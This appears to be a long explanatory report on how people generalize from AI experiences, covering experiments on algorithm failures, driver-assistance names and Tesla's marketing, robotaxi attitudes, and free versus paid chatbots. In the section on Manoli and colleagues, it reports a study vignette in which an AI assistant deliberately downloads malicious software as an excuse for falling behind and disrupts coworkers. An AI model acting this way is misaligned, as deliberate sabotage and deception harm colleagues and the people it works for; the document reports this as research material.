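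### Do all algorithms look alike?

Longoni and colleagues think that people generalize more about algorithms than about people because they see algorithms as more alike. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of other groups as more similar to one another than members of their own group. Participants in a separate survey did put algorithms outside their own group. They rated how far they belonged to the same group as various government algorithms at 1.86 out of 7, compared with 5.34 for government workers.

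In one experiment, 502 people predicted whether another state's algorithm or employee would fail, then rated how similar the algorithms or people doing such work across the country were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 for similarity, and people scored 4.46. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another measured variable, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure between algorithms and people. The rest of the gap was small enough to be chance.

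This analysis can't establish the cause, because participants rated similarity after making their predictions. Someone who has just predicted that a second algorithm will fail may rate algorithms as similar to be consistent with that prediction. The experiment gives better evidence against another explanation, that people generalize because they know little about AI. Participants took a 16-question quiz on AI and algorithms, and the gap was about as large among those who scored well as among those who scored badly. However, the quiz didn't cover everyday products such as Siri.

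The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changed how similar the algorithms seemed. Some of its 403 participants read a passage saying that states use different contractors to train their algorithms, so the algorithms have very little in common. Participants who did not read it rated the likelihood of failure at 5.28 on average for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. Those who read it gave average ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, a gap that could easily be due to chance. If people simply disliked algorithms, learning that the algorithms differ from one another should not have narrowed the gap.

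But the passage stated very bluntly that it would be "hard to group these algorithms in one homogeneous group", so participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. A newspaper article that names the contractor would probably have a much smaller effect.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, they also found that people generalize more from AI errors than from comparable human errors, but they link this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true. Someone might think the Arkansas and Kentucky algorithms are quite different, but still believe that only a human official would hear about the mistake in Arkansas and take more care. To reassure that person, Kentucky would have to explain what its developers had changed since the failure, and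 the name of its contractor would hardly matter.

### Oversight, discomfort and applying for benefits

The gap disappeared when a person had the final say. After reading about a failure in Michigan, 304 people judged a system in Ohio. They rated the chance of wrong calculations at 5.39 if Ohio's algorithm would decide alone, but only 4.30 if it would assist a human decision-maker. Those who read about human officials in both states gave a rating of 4.60. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates transference. A simpler explanation is that people expect a human to catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. If so, they may still think the algorithms in Michigan and Ohio are alike. Their expectation may also be wrong, since a busy official may approve whatever the algorithm suggests.

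People who felt uncomfortable with new technology generalized more. In an experiment with 400 people, participants first rated statements about technology, such as that it always seems to fail at the worst possible time. The gap between how much people generalized from an algorithm's failure and from a person's grew with discomfort, and was statistically detectable only above 3.17 on a five-point scale. The average participant scored 3.41, so the gap was detectable even at an average level of discomfort. The researchers measured discomfort but didn't vary it, so people may generalize because of something else that accompanies it, such as a bad experience with an automated service.

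Three experiments asked people whether they would use a public service in their own state if they needed it. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had made mistakes elsewhere, and that their own state also used an algorithm or a person. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7 on which higher numbers mean that they were less willing to apply:

| Service | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Share of the gap linked to expecting another failure |
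|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299, nationally representative | 3.15 | 2.63 | 25% |
| Cash assistance for families | 201 current or expecting parents | 3.97 | 2.93 | 30% |
| Help with consumer complaints | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the mediation results, suggests that most of the reluctance did not come from generalizing from a failure. People may not want an algorithm to decide their case, however accurate it is. In a similar experiment about preventing child abuse, participants' trust in a police department averaged 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Again, only about a quarter of the gap was linked to expecting another failure.

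Participants were also responding to a hypothetical need. A parent who can't pay the rent may apply regardless of what she thinks of the algorithm. Distrust that spreads from one agency to another could also increase demand for regulation, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Distrust and blame in other experiments

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, studied whether people who see one algorithm perform poorly become less willing to use unrelated ones. Participants worked on several tasks with the help of algorithms, so they saw the poor performance firsthand instead of reading about it. According to a summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues proposed that this happens because poor performance lowers people's confidence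 in what humans and AI can achieve together. This differs from the mechanism Longoni and colleagues suggest, because people could lose that confidence without thinking that all algorithms are alike. The experiment was not designed to compare spillover between algorithms with spillover between people.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied moral judgments instead of judgments of ability. In two experiments, people read about either an AI or a human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its coworkers' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing happened. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and others like it, were to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal against orders.

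The first experiment, with 720 people, asked about chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The second, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about AIs and humans in general. These are the average ratings of each group, from 1 to 7:

| Group | After the neutral act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
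| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One bad assistant, Ezal, made people think worse of both chatbot assistants and human assistants. The effect was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). When people were asked about AIs and humans in general, Ezal's behavior lowered their opinion of AIs but hardly affected their opinion of humans.

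Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest, like Longoni and colleagues, that people see AIs as more similar to each other than humans are, but they didn't test this explanation. The second experiment also differed from the first in that participants saw a name, judged a much broader group, and rated both humans and AIs.

People may also have changed their opinion of humans less because they know more about them. An adult has met thousands of people and heard about many crimes, so she learns almost nothing new about humanity from one more dishonest human assistant. If she has hardly any experience of how AIs behave at work, a single case should change her opinion of them more. The term "double standard" is also misleading because, even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally (3.61) than they rated humans after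 reading about a human who had done nothing wrong (4.05).

People still generalized when the AI had a name, but nobody had heard of Ezal before. News reports of a failure often name a well-known company. Longoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 299 people read about a mistake by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and then rated the chance that another algorithm, person or brand would fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants mostly attributed the brand's mistake to its employees. A headline about ChatGPT names both a brand and an AI, so we can't tell from this experiment how far people would generalize from such a headline.

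### When one failure is evidence about another

Longoni and colleagues suggest that people may be wrong to generalize from one AI system's failure to others, because government agencies either hire various contractors or build their own systems. They base this on a 2020 report about federal agencies, but most of their experiments were about state agencies. They also didn't compare the systems themselves, and two states could well have hired the same contractor.

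The ratings can't show that people overreacted either. If more than a third of benefit calculations are inaccurate, any algorithm or official handling thousands of cases will almost certainly get some wrong, so the literal answer to the question is 7 in both cases. Instead, the people who read about a human failure may have been wrong to treat it as one employee's fault, since officials in both states may have had the same confusing rules and too little time.

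Many products now run on the same few AI models, so a failure in one can be good evidence about another. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organizations rely on the same algorithm. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of several banks that assess borrowers the same way, so anyone rejected by one is rejected by all. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that systems built on a shared model can make correlated errors.

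But a product can also fail because of something its maker added to the model. Vardhan (2026) argues in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* that most failures in real use start in the parts around the model, such as the software that feeds it data.

Suppose that a tax app invents a deduction, and its user wonders whether another tax app would do the same. She thinks that one model in five has this fault, and that there is a 60% chance that the model caused the mistake, rather than something the app's maker added. If she knows that both apps use the same model, the chance that the other app has a faulty model is

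0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 20% = 68%

If she knows that the apps use unrelated models, the chance stays at 20%. Usually she won't know. If she thinks the apps are as likely to share a model as not, her estimate should be 44%, halfway between the figures for shared and unrelated models. If Vardhan is right and the chance that the model caused the mistake is only 20%, her estimate should drop to 28%. In either case, she should be more suspicious of the other app, but how much more depends on whether the apps share a model and whether the model caused the mistake, which companies rarely tell their customers.

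How far to generalize from a failure therefore depends on its cause. If a shop's chatbot quotes an old returns policy because an employee gave it the wrong document, customers have reason to be careful with that shop's chatbot, but not with a bank's chatbot that uses the same model. If the model itself invents a court case, other products built on it may do so too. Some faults, such as ChatGPT's early trouble with the letters in "strawberry", come partly from a design that most language models share, so it was reasonable to expect similar mistakes from a rival company's chatbot. None of these failures is much evidence about a navigation app or a formula for disability benefits, which work completely differently from language models.

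A lawsuit against the electronics retailer Best Buy shows why the cause of a failure matters. Best Buy had hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored customers' shopping behavior and limited what they could return. The algorithm wrongly banned many customers from returning products, and they sued Best Buy and other companies that had automated their refund policies. Longoni and colleagues cite this as an example of how transference could harm other companies. But if those companies had also hired The Retail Equation, the customers had good reason to suspect them too.

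### Whether successes spread too

There is little evidence on whether people generalize from one AI's success to other AIs. Longoni and colleagues studied only failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared an immoral act with a neutral one and left good acts to later research. If people generalize because AIs seem alike to them, a success should improve their opinion of other AIs too. Manoli and colleagues cite studies of a similar effect among humans, in which a friendly encounter with one member of another group often improved people's opinion of the whole group.

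People may still generalize less from successes than from failures. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones. Failures also get more attention. Longoni and colleagues note that the press had reported more than 370 incidents linked to AI and algorithms in three years, 140 of them in government. A state that calculates benefits correctly is unlikely to make the news. A surprising success, such as AI solving a famous mathematics problem, might change people's opinion of AI in general much more, but none of these experiments tested one.

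Researchers could test whether one AI system's failure changes how people judge another by having participants read about a success, a failure or neither, and then asking all of them about a different system. The group that read about neither would also show how much of the gap between judgments of algorithms and judgments of people existed before anyone read about a failure.

When two products share a model, a success in one is in some ways better evidence about the other than a failure is. If an app solves a difficult problem without looking up the answer, its model must be able to solve it, and other apps that use the model may be able to as well. If the app fails, the model may still be capable, because the problem could be in the instructions or documents the app gave it. But someone deciding whether to let an app file her tax return needs to know how often it makes mistakes, and she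 can learn very little about that from one correct deduction.

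## Driver assistance mistaken for self-driving

A driver whose car has steered itself along a highway for an hour has seen the system work but doesn't know how often it fails. Driver assistance is an unusually well-documented case. Researchers have measured how much people overestimate it, and California has taken action against a company for encouraging them to do so. Driverless cars now carry passengers in several American cities, and surveys suggest that people may underestimate them.

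### Who is driving

Engineers sort driving automation into levels, as *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) explains. At Level 2, the system controls the car's speed and its position in the lane, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road constantly, ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist are Level 2 systems. From Level 3 upward, the car drives itself in at least some conditions. A Level 3 car may ask a person to take over, while a Level 4 car needs no help within certain limits, such as a particular city. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

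On a clear highway, a Level 2 car and a self-driving car can look the same from the inside, but the difference matters when conditions get difficult. The American motoring federation AAA tested Level 2 systems and reported in *What's In A Name?* (2018) that poor lane markings, unusual traffic patterns and stationary vehicles could all make them fail.

### What drivers expect from a name

The best-known study of product names is *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), which reports a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers. IIHS asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers what they thought was safe to do while a Level 2 system was running. Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, so about 800 people judged each name. The drivers weren't told which company made the system or what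 it could do.

IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other driver assistance system names. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. For every activity in the survey, the share of people who thought it would be safe was highest for Autopilot.

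The names caused these differences, but people may have been reacting to more than the words themselves. Some would have recognized Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about Tesla. People also underestimated Super Cruise. General Motors designed it to let drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, but at least two-thirds of those asked about it didn't think that was safe.

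In a 2018 AAA survey, 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to be able to drive the car by themselves. In AAA's January 2023 survey, 22% expected such systems to do so "without any supervision", ITS Digest reported, and nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that would drive while they slept. The drop may partly reflect the stricter wording, since a car that holds its lane and speed does drive by itself in a loose sense.

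### One car with two descriptions

Singer and Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C., who had never used a Level 2 system, and put them in a Cadillac with Super Cruise and all its branding covered. Half of the drivers, chosen at random, learned to use the system under the name "AutonoDrive" from upbeat material about its abilities. The others learned to use it under the name "DriveAssist" from material that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions of the material contained the same safety information, and neither contained false statements.

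AAA (2020) published some of the differences between the groups:

| Belief about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Would make them more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| Would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| Can avoid a car that steers into them from the side | 42% | 4% |
| Can slow down by itself for a tight curve | 56% | 27% |

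The last two beliefs are wrong. About 19 of the 45 people in one group thought the system could avoid a car coming from the side, against two of 45 in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. All the training materials had stated explicitly that the system couldn't respond to vehicles at its sides.

Yet 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered that they had to watch the road at all times, so people can know this rule and still overestimate the car. A driver who watches the road because the manual requires it, but expects the car to avoid a merging truck, may wait too long before she steers. When the car handed back control without advance warning, drivers in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond, and a car going 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in five seconds.

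The experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the sales pitch, because Singer and Jenness changed both together. It does show that one easy drive raised people's expectations of the system in harder situations. After driving about 31 miles on a highway with light traffic, both groups were more confident that it could handle a steep hill, a tight curve taken too fast and a work zone with shifted lanes, all of which were beyond its abilities.

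More driving may correct this, but perhaps only if the system fails while the driver is watching. Singer and Jenness describe a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which some of the 51 participants read a description of adaptive cruise control that left out its problems. Their trust started high, fell over three drives and ended up lower than the trust of participants who had read an accurate description. In a later study on real roads, 15 people drove the same route ten times and tended to forget the limitations they had learned about but never encountered.

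Seeing a demonstration also raised confidence. A researcher showed some of Singer and Jenness's participants the system on the road, while others read a guide or watched a video. Those who saw the demonstration kept their hands and feet off the controls the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the car gave back control.

### People who use these systems regularly

Owners have far more experience than anyone in these experiments. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 604 people who regularly used one of three systems. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. IIHS first released the main results in October 2022.

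Super Cruise owners were the most likely to treat their cars as self-driving, even though the name "Super Cruise" sounded much less capable than "Autopilot" to the drivers in Teoh's survey. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points out that Super Cruise users can take their hands off the wheel and that its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. Drivers probably learn more from what the car lets them do than from what the system is called. However, the owners also differed. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and most owners of both were men, so Mueller and colleagues can't say how much of the gap is due to the product.

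People can be "comfortable treating" a car as self-driving without believing that it is. They may know the system's limits and take the risk anyway, as people do when they speed. Still, many of these owners said they had needed to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been.

Americans have since become better at telling the levels apart. In an April 2026 study by the market research company JD Power and a group at MIT, 58% of 2,898 vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, up from 43% in 2024 (JD Power, *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled*, 2026).

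### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets with a man at the wheel. The opening text said he was there only for legal reasons and ended, "The car is driving itself." Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, shared the video on Twitter as proof that "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", as This Is Tucson recounts.

Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, described in a July 2022 deposition how the company made its 2016 video promoting self-driving technology. Reuters reported his testimony the following January. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), which carried the Reuters report, Elluswamy said the car wasn't using technology Tesla had deployed. The video showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one, which he said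 the system could not do at the time. Drivers reportedly took over during test runs. Xural's *Tesla's 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company's engineer testifies* quotes him as saying the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system", rather than what customers could buy.

People who watched the video and concluded that a Tesla could drive itself were believing what Tesla told them, not generalizing badly. Even an honest video of one perfect trip would have been weak evidence, because a company can keep filming until it gets one. A car that completes a route without help only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. Before trusting a car without watching it, a person needs to know how often it fails as well as that it once succeeded.

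Nobody measured how many people the video convinced. Elluswamy testified in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed in Mountain View, California. Fortune (2023) reports that the car hadn't detected his hands on the wheel at impact and that he may have been playing a game on his phone. That is consistent with him trusting the system too much, but it doesn't show what led him to trust it.

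### California's rules on names

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) prohibits car makers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car can drive autonomously, or that the feature does something it doesn't do. They must also give every buyer a notice that describes the feature's functions and limits. Singer and Jenness's results suggest that the ban on misleading language will do more good than the notice, since the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system despite receiving accurate information about its limits.

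Meanwhile, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, had been building a case against Tesla over marketing that dated from May 2021. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

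An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. The judge found that the Autopilot name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer license for 30 days.

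The survey and experimental evidence is a better guide than a count of complaints to whether drivers overestimate their cars, because a driver who does so has no reason to complain until her car fails to do what she expects. Tesla pointed to a lack of complaints, objecting that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", as Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports.

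By February 17, 2026, Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". A few days before February 17, it also sued to overturn the ruling, complaining that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, as Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports.

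In October 2026, Tesla's European websites began calling its driver assistance system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while its American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) notes that Dutch regulators, who approved a more restricted version in April, had stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving". Neither Teoh nor Singer and Jenness tested a name that includes "full self-driving" and then qualifies it in brackets. Researchers could now do so fairly easily, because Tesla uses two names for very similar products.

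A judge allowed Californians who say Tesla misled them about their cars' self-driving hardware to sue as a group, finding that thousands of them had probably seen the claim on Tesla's website. A federal appeals court reversed this on October 16, 2026, holding that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen. The court didn't rule on whether the advertising was false, and the case continues (*Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, Claims Journal, 2026). Outside an experiment, it is very hard to trace a belief about a product to a particular advertisement.

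### Fear of cars that do drive themselves

Most Americans don't want to ride in a car with no driver. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey, the one that also asked about chatbots, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable in one. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 7% had ridden in one. An older study, JD Power (2024), asked about confidence. In all three, people who had taken a ride felt very different from people who hadn't:

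| Survey | Measure | Have ridden | Have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

Batur and Pendyala write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience". But people choose whether to ride, and nervous people mostly don't. If a ride never changed anyone's mind, their figures would imply that about 20% of comfortable people had ridden, compared with under 3% of everyone else, a ratio of roughly eight to one. That ratio is large but not implausible, since in the same survey adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college.

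JD Power's figure for people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never taken one is a little more informative. Of these, 34% were confident, compared with 20% of non-riders in the general population. Few people choose where to live because of robotaxis, so seeing the cars may have reassured some residents, though city residents differ from other Americans in many ways. Offering free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers would give a much clearer answer.

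Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has a very good crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured someone, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025 over the same distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused serious injury or death, but these are rare, so the numbers are small. Three months earlier, according to the Waymo safety dashboard, a 94% reduction amounted to 47 fewer crashes, or about three where human drivers would have had 50. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete, but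 a lot of data would have to be missing to close a gap of that size.

Some of the 71% of Americans surely underestimate driverless cars, but comparing the survey with the crash data doesn't show that all of them do. The survey questions were about "a driverless car", which could mean any company's car on any road, while Waymo's record covers one company in five areas. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver who trusts herself more than a robotaxi may be less wrong than one would think from the 82% figure.

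Comfort is also a poor measure of what people think a machine can do. In JD Power's 2026 study, 54% had high trust in a self-driving vehicle to pick up food, but only 31% trusted it to carry children. The vehicle would drive equally well on both trips, so people were responding to what they stood to lose.

A 2023 JD Power study came closer to asking about ability. It surveyed 408 people in Phoenix and San Francisco who had ridden in a robotaxi or seen one. Nearly 60% of both riders and non-riders said that robotaxis drove no better than humans, according to Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*. There was much less evidence then about how well robotaxis drove, and the cars came from more than one company, so the doubters may well have been right about some of them. Still, it is striking that riders were no more impressed than non-riders. A smooth ride can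 put a passenger at ease, but it can't show her whether the car crashes less often than she does, because most human drivers would also have got her there safely.

Public opinion hasn't followed the safety record. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that over those years drivers came to trust Level 2 systems more, though these still depend on the driver's attention, and became less comfortable with robotaxis, which don't. They may want to stay in control. Three in four people in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car manually if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation. People who had ridden in a driverless car were no less likely to want either.

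## Judging AI in 2026 by free chatbots

Two people who disagree about ChatGPT may have used quite different products, because OpenAI gives paying users stronger models than it gives free users. In 2026, several people in the AI industry argued that the public underestimates AI because most people only know the free version.

### The case that free users underrate AI

The argument reached its largest audience through an essay by Matt Shumer, who co-founded the AI company OthersideAI. He posted it on X in February 2026, and two days later X had counted 73 million views, though X's counts aren't always reliable, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026).

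In *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay shortened for Fortune, Shumer (2026) writes that he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find it finished. He says the AI writes the code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes the faults it finds. Shumer tells readers who were unimpressed by ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024 that they were right at the time, but that today's models are unrecognizable. He says most people still use free versions, which are "over a year behind what paying users have access to", and compares judging AI by them to judging smartphones by a flip phone. He also thinks people ask AI quick questions, as they would ask Google, when they should give it hours of real work.

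Others had made the argument before. Willison (2023) quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who used to ask his audiences which version of ChatGPT they had tried. Almost everyone had used the free version and almost no one had used GPT-4, which cost money. Free users have since received models better than GPT-4, but paying users now have models that are better still.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, made a more careful version of this argument in April 2026. His post on X describes a "growing gap in understanding of AI capability" between two groups. The first group tried free ChatGPT in the previous year and now laughs at its mistakes. The second pays for coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. People in this group have watched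 an agent finish work that would normally take days or weeks, so they take AI's progress and its risks to computer security more seriously.

Unlike Shumer, Karpathy doesn't think paying is enough to close the gap. Someone who spends $200 a month on AI but uses it for searching, writing and advice will see much less dramatic progress than a programmer. One reason is that AI developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works better for programming because a computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests, while there is no such test for good advice. The other reason is that businesses pay more for programming, so AI developers concentrate on it.

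On Karpathy's account, free users may be right about the chatbots they use. Someone who asks for dinner ideas and gets dull ones may be right that the chatbot is poor at suggesting meals. But she would be wrong to treat those ideas as evidence of what AI can do with code, because AI's abilities vary so much from task to task.

### Was the free version a year behind?

Shumer's claim about the free version was wrong if he meant the age of the model. Fast Company's *In defense of not paying for AI* (2026) called it "provably false". FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026), from the same month, supports this by reporting that free users had GPT-5.2 Instant, which subscribers also used for everyday tasks. GPT-5.2 was the model Shumer advised ChatGPT subscribers to select.

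But free users could send it only ten messages every five hours. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT then moved them to a weaker version. Anyone who followed Shumer's advice and gave free ChatGPT a long piece of work would soon have been using the weaker version.

The experts CNN interviewed about the essay disagreed over how much this matters. In *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*, Eadicicco quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, comparing free AI to an eager but inexperienced intern and paid AI to a seasoned one. Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University thought it "misguided" to judge AI's abilities by free services alone. James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saw no big difference between free and paid AI, because companies keep moving advanced features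 into their free plans. That week, for example, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6, which it said performed close to the Opus models in its paid plans.

They may have had different uses in mind. Etzioni was thinking of deep research and sophisticated documents, which he said users typically have to pay for. However similar the models were, only subscribers could use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for carrying out office tasks.

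Critics also questioned Shumer's evidence. He hadn't said which model he used or what kind of app it built, and some experts doubted that even a paid product could do what he described. Shumer told CNN that he mainly used GPT-5.3 Codex and that the app was of "medium to high complexity". In 2024 he had apologized after researchers accused him of exaggerating the performance of his own AI model. Pavón objects in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that nearly all of the evidence is personal. Shumer may well have described his Monday accurately, but his experience is only one case, just as a disappointed free user's is.

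Landay's objection to the essay's conclusion is harder to answer. Shumer expected AI to do to law, finance, medicine and most other work done on a screen what it had done to his own job. Landay replied that code has a logical structure and that a machine can test whether it works, whereas "many people's jobs are not structured in that way." Karpathy's explanation of why AI improved so quickly at programming supports Landay. Shumer accuses free users of generalizing from the few tasks they have tried, but he also generalizes from programming. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply that reuses Shumer's title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accept that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but call his other conclusions irresponsible.

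### What differs between the products

By autumn 2026, ChatGPT's plans differed more clearly in their models. OpenAI's GPT-6 came in three main versions, of which Luna was the weakest and Astra the strongest. This table combines a list of plans by Airefs (2026), a marketing firm, with the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*:

| Plan | Price per month | Usual model in chat | Access to Astra |
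|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Luna | None |
| Go | $8 | Luna | None |
| Plus | $20 | Sol | Only in the agent products, Work and Codex |
| Pro | $100 to $500 | Sol | In chat and in the agent products |

Subscribers may not see much of the strongest model either. OpenAI estimated that a Plus user could send Astra between 5 and 45 messages in five hours, compared with 350 to 3,000 for Luna. Employees on the standard business plan got 15 chat messages a month with GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra, according to OpenAI. Someone can pay for ChatGPT and still judge AI mostly by the middle model.

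How much the model matters depends on what the user asks. In August 2026, OpenAI moved free users from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Luna and gave subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares all three on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. For every 100 faulty responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would give 38 and Sol 32, so free users got most of the improvement on these questions without paying.

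Those questions had factual answers, and the difference may be larger for long or complicated work. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* found the gap "hard to miss" in its own tests and suggested that many people overlook it because they assume "ChatGPT is ChatGPT." OpenAI objected that free users were not being restricted to a weaker experience, since Luna was better than their previous model. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that they had lost all access to the company's best reasoning models.

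Products also differ in how long the model works on a problem before answering. Extra time lets a model try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which helps most with hard questions. Since August, free users have had a "Think" button that gives Luna more time, while subscribers have had a slider with several settings. These controls help only the people who use them, and most users ignored an earlier menu for switching models, according to The Decoder. A person who sees only quick answers may not know that the same chatbot can give better ones when it has more time.

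Tools can matter as much as the model. In an ordinary chat, a model may write a program that doesn't run, leaving the user to find the error and report it. An agent with access to a computer can run the program, read the error message and fix the problem before the user sees it. Free users have some tools, including web search, data analysis and image creation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. But companies tend to charge for agents that work for long periods, because they are expensive to run. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that ChatGPT would probably always have a free version, but he wouldn't promise a free version of the more independent assistant he expects to succeed it.

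Finally, opinions about AI go out of date. In the spring of 2026, viral videos showed ChatGPT's voice mode failing to work out whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash. Willison (2026) pointed out that people assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one, but that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model whose knowledge ended in April 2024. The failure was real and the product was current, but the videos were little evidence of what the best AI could do that spring. By September, voice mode could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions, depending on the user's plan (OpenAI, 2026).

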